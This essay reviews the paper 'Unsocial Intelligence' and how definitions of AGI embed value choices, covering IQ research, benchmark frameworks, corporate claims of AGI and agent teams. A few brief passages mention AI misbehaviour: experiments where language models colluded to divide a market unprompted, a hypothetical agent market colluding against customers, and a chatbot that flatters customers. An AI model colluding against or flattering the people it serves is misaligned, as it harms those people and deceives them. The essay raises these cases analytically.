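# "Unsocial Intelligence": a critique of the assumptions behind AGI discourse

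## What is "Unsocial Intelligence", and why does it say that no definition of AGI is free of values?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. The ambition goes back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on technology and its risks, and it spread after 2002, when Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as the title of a book they were editing. Researchers wanted to distinguish such systems from "narrow" AI, which does one kind of job in one kind of setting, but they have never agreed on what AGI would have to do. OpenAI's charter defines it as machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while another well-known test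 is whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that disagreement over how to define AGI is inherent to the subject, not a sign of sloppy thinking. They say every definition rests on political, social or ethical choices, which the people who write the definitions often present as technical.

### Authors and versions

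When "Unsocial Intelligence" came out, Borhane Blili-Hamelin worked with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Leif Hancox-Li with the company Vijil and Andrew Smart with Google Research. In *Making Intelligence* (2022), presented at the 2023 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li had already compared IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score and rank AI models. They found that both require someone to choose the tasks and to decide what would show that the tasks measure anything beyond themselves. They also found that a test in wide use starts to change what it measures. A school that gives more resources to children with high scores will later find that those children do better, and a field that ranks models on tasks suited to one design will put its money into that design.

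"Unsocial Intelligence" cites SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that averages eight tasks into one score meant to measure progress toward "general-purpose" understanding. It also cites HELM, a later benchmark whose creators included the detection of toxic language and said openly that they had picked their tasks for social importance.

In spring 2023 the researcher Talia Ringer proposed that a large group write a position paper on AGI, as Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* Blili-Hamelin had taken little interest in AGI before and came to the group through the comparison with IQ tests. The group soon found that people meant different things by AGI, so the three authors wrote "Unsocial Intelligence" to address that problem separately. The group's own paper followed in 2025.

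Blili-Hamelin and colleagues posted the first version of "Unsocial Intelligence" in January 2024 with the subtitle "a Pluralistic, Democratic, and Participatory Investigation of AGI Discourse". By May they had changed it to "An Investigation of the Assumptions of AGI Discourse". They published the final text on 16 October 2024 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues changed more than the title. The first subtitle described a pluralistic and democratic inquiry, while the abstract under the new subtitle proposes "paths" to imagining future forms of machine intelligence. In the AIES text, they also changed the heading of their conclusion from "Democratic Intelligence" to "Politically Legitimate Intelligence". They added a passage explaining that public participation need not mean a referendum on every question, since expertise remains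 indispensable. They had earlier hoped for a participatory vision of AGI, but now added a doubt about whether the concept is worth keeping. They dropped a statement that described them as outsiders both to research on human intelligence and to the AGI debate, and admitted that criticism from outside can become an assertion of power. The final text is more sceptical about the term, but its taxonomy and underlying argument hardly changed.

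### The argument

The argument starts from what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time, unlike "taller than two metres", which only describes. Someone who calls an act cruel reports that it caused suffering and also condemns it. Calling a person open-minded likewise both describes and praises them. Health is a less obvious example. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and applying that definition requires some view of what it is to live well.

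Set out step by step, the reasoning of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a thick concept. Whoever decides which abilities count as intelligent also decides, in part, which abilities deserve praise.
2. Which technologies are worth building is a question of values.
3. AGI is both a kind of intelligence and a technology that people hope to build, so it inherits both features.
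4. Disagreement over AGI is therefore partly disagreement over values, and technical work alone cannot settle it.

"Unsocial Intelligence" treats the values in definitions of AGI as choices on which people may reasonably differ, and says, "We don't see value-laden assumptions as a flaw." It describes OpenAI's definition, which many critics dislike, as perhaps the most explicit of all about the values behind it. The paper objects when people make such choices without saying so, or defend them as mere matters of measurement. It also argues that being open about values is not quite enough. If large companies are the only ones telling the public what AGI will be, it says, then whose values win becomes a question of "power divorced from legitimacy".

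The premise about technology fits some users of the term "AGI" better than others. A company that names AGI as its goal has plainly taken a view on what is worth building, but a researcher who forecasts AGI to warn against it has not, just as an epidemiologist who defines "pandemic" is not recommending one. The researcher's definition still reflects values, but these concern which dangers seem worth tracking rather than what is worth building.

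### General intelligence and factor analysis

Much of the case for calling intelligence thick comes from the quarrel over IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed summarising this pattern with a single hidden quantity, *g*, the general factor. A modern IQ test contains up to fifteen tasks, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among such scores. A test's "loading" is its correlation with the hidden variable. Researchers now attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to *g*.

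Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review three criticisms of it, one of which concerns racism and ableism. They cite evidence that teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect the scores of different groups differently, and disability advocates' objection that standardised tests ignore how a person manages in ordinary social life. Cave (2020) describes the history in *The Problem with Intelligence*. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find French children who needed special education. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank people. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to place "Nordic" people above everyone else, an analysis he later disowned. Cave concludes that this history shows what people have used the concept of intelligence for, but that it does not discredit psychometrics as a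 whole or decide whether *g* is real.

A small example helps explain the technical criticism of factor analysis. Suppose many people take three tests, A, B and C, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If a single factor explains these correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on that factor. Three loadings of √0.5, or about 0.71, fit the data exactly, and a psychologist could conclude that one general ability accounts for half of the variation in every test.

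Now suppose that there is no general ability. People have three skills, independent of one another and equally variable. Test A draws equally on skills 1 and 2, test B on skills 2 and 3, and test C on skills 3 and 1:

A = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, B = (s₂ + s₃)/√2, C = (s₃ + s₁)/√2

Tests A and B share only skill 2, so their correlation is ½ × the variance of s₂, which is 0.5 when each skill has a variance of 1. The same holds for the other two pairs. No skill is common to all three tests, yet factor analysis would still return one factor with loadings of 0.71, because it uses only the correlations, which are identical in both worlds. One would have to intervene to tell the two worlds apart. Coaching people in skill 2 would raise their scores on A and B but not C, whereas improving a general ability would raise all three.

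The example makes the criticism look slightly stronger than it is. With three tests there are as many loadings as correlations, so a single factor will fit almost any set of positive correlations. Ten tests give 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. The criticism still holds, because even when a single factor fits, researchers learn something about the pattern of correlations but not its cause, since other structures may produce the same pattern.

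The last charge is that intelligence testing is circular, because psychologists set aside most of what "intelligence" means, keep whatever their tests can capture, and then check new tests against old ones. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. The charge seems overstated, since Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves list studies in which IQ scores predict health, length of life, education and occupation, none of which is an intelligence test. They reply that these outcomes count as validation only because people care about them. That is a good point about values, but it doesn't show that the validation is circular.

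The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham accept that definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures, but they propose that researchers study *g* instead, since its boundaries are a matter of "statistical observation". In 2019 they reported finding *g* in 31 non-Western nations and called this strong evidence that it is universal. The finding is evidence against the view that the correlations between test scores are peculiar to the West. It does not answer the criticism of factor analysis, because overlapping skills would produce the same correlations as a general ability in those nations too.

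It also leaves some choice about what to measure. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that *g* is only the top level of a standard scheme, with families of abilities such as working memory below it and single tasks below those. Psychologists disagree about the families, whose number and content depend on which tests are used. A researcher can also treat *g* as shorthand for a set of correlations, without claiming anything about their causes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this may answer both the circularity charge and the criticism of factor analysis, and some definitions of AGI take the same approach.

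The argument about AGI depends less on these criticisms of factor analysis than the space given to them suggests. The problem with factor analysis has nothing to do with values and would also arise in a study of soil. Even if *g* turned out to be a real cause, intelligence could still be a thick concept, because equating *g* with intelligence would still involve deciding that this ability deserves the name. The criticisms matter more for attempts to find a *g* in AI systems, because those attempts have the same statistical weakness.

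### What the argument supports

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues define "value-laden" to mean that political, social and ethical values "can and should" shape a concept. This definition conflates three claims that need different support: that people choose definitions for reasons of value, that the term they define is itself evaluative, and that values ought to shape the definition.

The claim about people's reasons is the best supported, but it needs a limit. Otherwise it would cover every definition, since people always define terms for some purpose. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* provides a useful limit by counting a choice as value-laden only if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius is not value-laden by this test because it has no such consequences. The choice between defining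 AGI by paid work and defining it by housework seems to meet both conditions, since no experiment could show that one is the true meaning of the term, and the choice may affect where money and research go.

Even so, disagreement among experts does not prove that they differ over values. People once disagreed about what heat was, and better physics settled the matter. Better science could also settle some of the disagreement over AGI. "Unsocial Intelligence" half concedes this in a footnote, which calls it an empirical question whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results, and suggests that definitions should leave the question open. The conclusion of the paper's argument therefore needs the word "partly".

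Values can guide the choice of a definition without making the defined term evaluative. Doctors may define a fever as a temperature above 38°C because they care about patients, but checking for one takes only a thermometer. Similarly, if a definition of AGI named fifty tasks and a pass mark, two people who disagreed about whether such a machine would be a good thing could still agree that it had passed. Thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, are somewhat harder to define this way. Alexandrova and Fabian hold that a scientific definition of something like wellbeing or sustainability itself requires an evaluative standard, often a controversial one. Cave's history is also good evidence that "intelligence" has ordinarily been used to praise and rank people. So the claim that AGI is an evaluative term holds for the way companies and newspapers use it, where much of its appeal comes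 from the ordinary word. The claim is weaker for a list of tasks whose makers are willing to drop the word "intelligence", though few have been.

Anderson (2002), in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, attributes to feminist philosophers of science the view that social and political values enter into science, and that science should not aim to be neutral between them. The second claim, about what ought to happen, does not follow from the first. Prejudice has shaped a good deal of science, for example, but that does not mean it should have. The thickness of the concept of intelligence shows by itself at most that defining it requires a value judgement. Demanding perfect neutrality is therefore pointless, but a critic could still ask researchers to keep such judgements as few and as uncontroversial as they can.

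Blili-Hamelin and colleagues need a further argument to get to "ought", and they give one later in the paper. They argue from inductive risk that when wrongly accepting a claim could do serious social harm, values should influence how much evidence people require before accepting it. They extend this from scientific claims to definitions because a definition of AGI favours some goals, tasks and beings over others. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on definitions having large effects in the world, which is a factual matter that an analysis of the concept cannot establish. It also leaves open which values should count. In another paper, Anderson complains that her own field had taken value judgements for granted and so had been slow to develop criteria for distinguishing legitimate uses of them from illegitimate ones.

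Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li offered one such criterion in their earlier work on benchmarks. Ethical values may guide researchers' background decisions, such as which tasks to include and what kind of validity to ask for. After that, only considerations that bear on the truth should govern how they judge the results. Applied to AGI, this criterion would let people argue politically over what the term should mean, then use evidence to judge whether a particular machine has met the definition.

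## Which choices do definitions of AGI make, and does the list fit today's definitions?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by nine choices that they argue evidence alone does not settle. Two of these are individualism, the view that intelligence is a property of single agents, and the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. The other seven concern what a machine would have to do and how anyone would check that it had. Many of the definitions differ in emphasis without contradicting one another, so the list is more useful for asking questions about a definition than for sorting definitions into categories.

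### What a machine would have to do

The best-known definition based on economic value is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". In Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that OpenAI's definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable, and they credit the point to *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). But the objection in *Levels of AGI* is narrower. Some tasks that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, so economic value may not cover all of intelligence. This implies nothing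 about which work is worth more. An economist who defines AGI by paid work in order to forecast unemployment need not think that raising children matters less.

Definitions also differ on whether AGI needs a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires one, but *Levels of AGI* leaves this requirement out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the exclusion "unexplained" and see it as a value judgement that ranks mental work above physical work and may influence which machines people build.

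*Levels of AGI* gives reasons for not requiring physical tasks, so "unexplained" is wrong, at least for the January 2024 version. Morris and colleagues note that most definitions cover only non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. They allow that a machine may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge, and they conclude that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a requirement. These reasons are rather weak and don't settle the matter, so a milder form of the criticism still holds. The lag in robotics would make a definition with physical tasks harder to meet, but it doesn't show that such a definition is mistaken. And if physical skill adds to generality, it is odd to leave it out of a measure of generality.

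Nearly everyone who prefers the term "AGI" wants a machine that is good at many things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether that is a desirable goal, and point out that people are not all good at everything either. They name the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the main exception, because on their reading he denies that human-level AI or superintelligence requires general intelligence. Yet Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines its subject as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The two are consistent only if "generality" can mean either how a system works or what it can do. Bostrom leaves open how a system gets its results, so it might consist of many specialised parts, but he does require results in nearly every domain. The taxonomy lists him under "generality is not necessary", which is true only of how the system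 works.

A related choice is whether to define AGI by its inner workings or by its results. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" had to literally have a mind, while *Levels of AGI* counts only what a system can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice affects which research gets funded, and cite a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. They also discuss Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson," which holds that building human-like thinking into machines tends to work less well than general methods that use more computing power. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, by contrast, expects more useful systems to come from studying the brain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for whom the systems would be useful. Their question is fair, but Sutton and Summerfield also disagree about what will work, and experience can settle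 that.

### How anyone would check

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they include a way to measure progress. Bostrom compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity, which nobody knows how to measure, whereas Morris and colleagues want a definition that researchers can test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens to argue that demanding measurement favours some people over others, even though it looks neutral. Common standards help large institutions coordinate and automate decisions. Less powerful groups sometimes resist such decisions by insisting that certain things cannot be measured.

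Anyone defining AGI must also choose which tasks count. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Those models were poor at arithmetic and factual accuracy, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that the two researchers thought these abilities less important, and complain that they did not explain why. Agüera y Arcas has since given a reason, which Musser reported in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine which masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. His choice of tasks, which looked like a value judgement, was therefore at least partly a scientific hypothesis about how abilities are related, and evidence can count against it. The hypothesis fails in people, since patients who lose their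 language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but Agüera y Arcas argues that language models do not separate language from other abilities in this way.

The last choice is whether to import *g*, the general factor from IQ research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and others that looked for such a factor in machines' test results. They object that this approach inherits the weaknesses of factor analysis and the assumptions about which human abilities count. The 2021 paper also proposes a separate measure of generality, based on how one agent's success varies with task difficulty, which doesn't require comparing agents across a population. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar complaint about François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which limits the relevant tasks to those within human experience.

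### "Levels of AGI" as a neutral yardstick

A deflationary definition seems to avoid all this, because its proponents offer it only as a shared label. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take *Levels of AGI* as their main example. Its stated purpose is to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

The framework grades systems by performance and generality. Level 0 means no AI. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In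 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and judged that no system had reached "Competent AGI".

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one language can serve all three purposes, and the way the levels work supports this doubt. A model that equals an unskilled person at most tasks but outdoes 99% of chemists at designing poisons would be rated "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating describes its progress fairly but is a poor guide to its danger. Morris and colleagues see this difficulty and in effect accept that risk needs a second scale. They warn that a system might learn chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, ask developers to publish the mixture of levels behind the overall grade, and suggest linking a future benchmark to the danger levels in the safety policy of Anthropic, another AI company.

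Another criticism is less accurate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that *Levels of AGI* rejects Suleyman's test because the test might create "alignment risks", and they take this as a sign of an undeclared aim. Morris and colleagues do list that as a drawback, since a machine told only to make money may do harm in the process. But they also praise the test for its complex, realistic task, and they place Suleyman's idea within their own "Competent AGI" level. They also openly mention their interest in risk in the abstract.

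The levels are modeled on those that SAE International, an engineering body, uses to grade self-driving cars. SAE presented its levels as an aid to clear communication. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the researchers Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen argued in 2021 that the SAE levels also promote a single, expert-led vision of transport with automation as its future. Levels for AGI could have the same effect. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this with a separate autonomy scale that starts at "No AI", and they say that the right degree of autonomy need not be the highest available. Their capability levels lead up to superintelligence and carry no similar warning.

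Even so, people can measure progress toward AGI without endorsing it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that an earlier deflationary proposal, by Sam Adams and others in 2012, assumes that AGI is worth achieving. But people who fear AGI have at least as much reason to want to measure progress toward it. The stronger objection is that any such measure suits some purposes better than others, and its designers should say which purpose they had in mind.

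The common language is not yet widely shared, either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as genuine AGI at any level, but their table lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as "Emerging AGI".

### Definitions based on human psychology

The most precise recent definition comes from a group of more than thirty researchers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to be at least as versatile and as capable in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard scheme with *g* at the top. They adapt tests designed for people and give each of ten abilities 10% of the total:

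| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

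Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth. The weights make a large difference to the total. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would have 29 points out of 30, or 97%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the same ten scores in other ways, which penalise a system for being very weak at any ability. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scores zero for storing new memories, so its geometric mean is zero.

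The weights affect how far away AGI looks and how fast researchers seem to be approaching it, but not what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, and with any positive weights a system can reach that only by getting full marks on every ability. What counts as AGI therefore depends on the list of abilities and the tests for them.

The taxonomy helps here by directing attention to that list. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out economic value, saying they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, yet their tests of speed include how fast a system moves a mouse pointer. The reading and writing tests cover English punctuation and spelling, and a sample general-knowledge question asks who the president of the United States is. A well-educated adult in Japan could fail some of these tests. Blili-Hamelin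 and colleagues predicted this sort of problem when they warned that researchers who borrow from IQ testing also borrow its assumptions about which abilities matter.

The category for *g* in "Unsocial Intelligence" fits less well. Hendrycks and colleagues use a map of human abilities but do not look for a general factor in machines, so the criticism of factor analysis applies only to how that map was made. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the successor to its levels, similarly proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Both schemes also blur the line between processes and outcomes, because they test only what a system can do but group the results by how human minds work.

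The taxonomy has no heading for some differences between definitions, such as which people the machine is compared with. "Human-level" could refer to an unskilled person, a typical adult, a graduate or the best specialist in each field, and a machine might reach one standard years before another. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that also covers the most exceptional human achievements. Both terms concern cognitive tasks and results, so the taxonomy would classify them the same way.

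The list also omits autonomy, although OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a similar gap in definitions based on human psychology, which leave open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it. This matters in practice because an employer can replace a worker with a machine that acts unprompted, but may need to keep the worker if someone has to direct it.

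The following table applies the taxonomy to three definitions and adds these two choices at the end.

| Choice | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Most economically valuable work | One kind of value among several | Left out |
| Physical tasks | Not stated | Not required | Left out |
| Processes or outcomes | Outcomes | Outcomes | Outcomes, grouped by human ability |
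| Generality | Most such work | Most cognitive tasks | All ten abilities |
| Measurability | No test given | Levels, but no benchmark | Score from 0% to 100% |
| Choice of tasks | Not listed | Left for later agreement | Adapted from tests for people |
| Use of *g* | None | None | Human map of abilities only |
| Comparison group | "Humans" | Skilled adults, by percentile | A well-educated adult |
| Autonomy | Required | Separate scale | Not stated |

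### The Microsoft clause

For years a great deal of money depended on what OpenAI meant by AGI, because under its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over time. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

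The clause is now gone. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI continues its payments to Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the clause no longer applied, and in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the term AGI no longer has any effect in the contract.

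The reported clause gives Blili-Hamelin and colleagues a very good example of a definition with consequences, but it also shows that "economic value" is too broad a category. The category covers both the charter, which concerns how well machines work, and the clause, which concerned how much money one company's machines could earn. A system could outperform people at most jobs and make little profit because competitors sold the same service cheaply. A company could also make $100 billion from a system that did only a few things well.

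### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, citing a report in The New Stack). Five days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was the second time he had said so that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

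Neither man defined AGI, so their statements cannot be classified under the taxonomy. Their commercial interest does not make them wrong, but nobody can check their claims without a definition.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), checks Astra against a long list of proposed tests and concludes that none is generally accepted. Astra's results vary widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It has no results on some of the tests.

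Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the set-up. This benchmark, part of a series that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the system must work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, but which one describes Astra depends on whether the preserved reasoning counts as part of the system. A definition of AGI would have to specify that too. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

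The AGI Society raises a similar question about OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the proof within days of these claims. According to the company, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it does not show that Astra alone is generally intelligent.

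Researchers who have worked on AGI for decades also disagree about Astra. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because he separates generality from the level of performance. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The taxonomy covers both views, as disagreements over generality and the choice of tasks. It does not cover the objection of Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, who thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power.

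Bach is concerned with efficiency, which some researchers treat as central to intelligence. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, and counts both the data and the energy it uses to adapt. He also gives embodiment a different role than the taxonomy does. He argues that what a program achieves depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines success, so it makes little sense to call the program intelligent by itself. He wants researchers to assess program, body and surroundings as one system, and a coffee test would not meet that standard merely because it involved a robot.

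## What would it mean to treat intelligence as social, and what does the paper recommend?

The "unsocial" in the title refers to individualism, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe two forms of it. Ontological individualism is the view that only individual agents can be intelligent. Methodological individualism means measuring intelligence by testing agents while they act alone. IQ testing involves both, because a child takes the test without help and gets a personal score. Most AI benchmarks test and score models the same way.

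A social test can still assess an individual, as when a researcher puts one chatbot into a group discussion and scores only the chatbot. A group can also take a test that isn't social, such as a mathematics exam that a team sits together.

According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Bostrom rejects the ontological form. He counts firms, work teams, gossip networks and even humankind as a whole as ways of increasing intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider it an open ethical question whether developers should aim to match a person or a society, and they add that building neither is also an option.

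"Unsocial Intelligence" is a little more definite about measurement. It suggests that many AI systems have done unexpected harm because developers tested them on tasks without a social setting. Later experiments support this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) describes simulated markets in which competing language models divided up the market without being told to collude. In other experiments, populations of models developed strong shared biases even though the individual models had none. Tests on one model at a time would have missed both effects. A researcher can accept that such tests miss group effects and still think that only individuals are intelligent.

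### Intelligence as performance

Blair Attard-Frost goes further than Bostrom, defining intelligence as "value-dependent" cognitive performance (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the definition as "value-laden cognitive performance"). On this account, intelligence is a quality of what someone or something does in a particular setting, as judged by an audience with its own values. A conventional test of a customer-service chatbot would count the queries it resolves. Attard-Frost would also consider the abilities and values of its customers and designers, because these affect both how well the chatbot does and what counts as doing well.

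Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend contextual accounts of this kind but concede that these may be harder to turn into measurements and may make it harder to compare systems in different settings. Suppose one chatbot resolves 80% of queries at a phone company and another resolves 60% at a hospital. The gap may only mean that patients ask harder questions. A hospital choosing between the two should test both on its own patients' queries. But a researcher who wants to track progress over ten years needs the same test every time. Contextual testing therefore seems better suited to deciding where to use a system than to defining AGI, since people want a definition of AGI mostly for comparisons.

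If an audience's values decide what is intelligent, a chatbot that flatters customers who enjoy flattery would seem to qualify, a difficulty that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not discuss. Attard-Frost deliberately leaves open which values should count, so any reason to prefer democratic values to commercial ones has to come from outside the account.

### Agent teams and agent societies

In 2024 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found it "hard to envision" how AI would differ if developers aimed at collective intelligence. Developers now run large teams of agents, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest well-documented case. Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanging messages within their group, and found the proof after about 88 hours.

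OpenAI's staff had some groups of agents try to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others try to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them this solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were very long, the agents did most of their work between messages.

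The result makes collective AI much easier to envision. But the agents did not choose the problem, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so it seems the group should not get all the credit for the proof.

Lee and colleagues would not call such a team a society. They require four things of an agent society:

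- Each agent has objectives of its own, or its user's, that it can pursue even against the interests of the others.
- The agents share rules, with some way of settling disputes.
- The agents make their own decisions.
- The population is large, and its members keep interacting over time.

Agents that write, run and review code for one project have different jobs but a single purpose, so Lee and colleagues would class them as a "coordinated hive-mind". The Navier–Stokes team was large enough, but it too served one goal. Lee and colleagues think nobody has yet built an agent society that meets all four conditions. They say that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but that its public posts do not show how far users are steering their agents.

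A population that met all four conditions might still not be socially intelligent in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' sense. None of the conditions concerns the people the agents affect, so a market in which thousands of agents colluded against their customers could meet all four.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closer. They expect machine intelligence to be "plural, social", and argue that human intelligence was already collective. As part of their evidence, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different points of view, and that prompting for more debate improves the answers. They also report that training that rewards only correct answers increases this debate. Debate inside one model may well improve its reasoning, but it involves nobody with a stake in the outcome.

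Evans and colleagues' proposals for institutions bear more directly on politics. They want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another and the systems of private companies, with people still involved. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. They compare this arrangement to a courtroom, which works because the roles of "judge" and "jury" are well defined regardless of who fills them. This is where they differ most from the democratic tradition behind "Unsocial Intelligence", in which it matters a great deal who takes part.

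### Democracy as a way of finding things out

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take their idea of social intelligence from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey thought people in a democracy apply intelligence to shared problems by bringing conflicts of interest into the open and examining them in light of wider interests. The later philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded that a society needs democracy to fully apply its intelligence to social problems. This view counts working out which goals are worth having as part of intelligence, so it conflicts with the instrumentality thesis.

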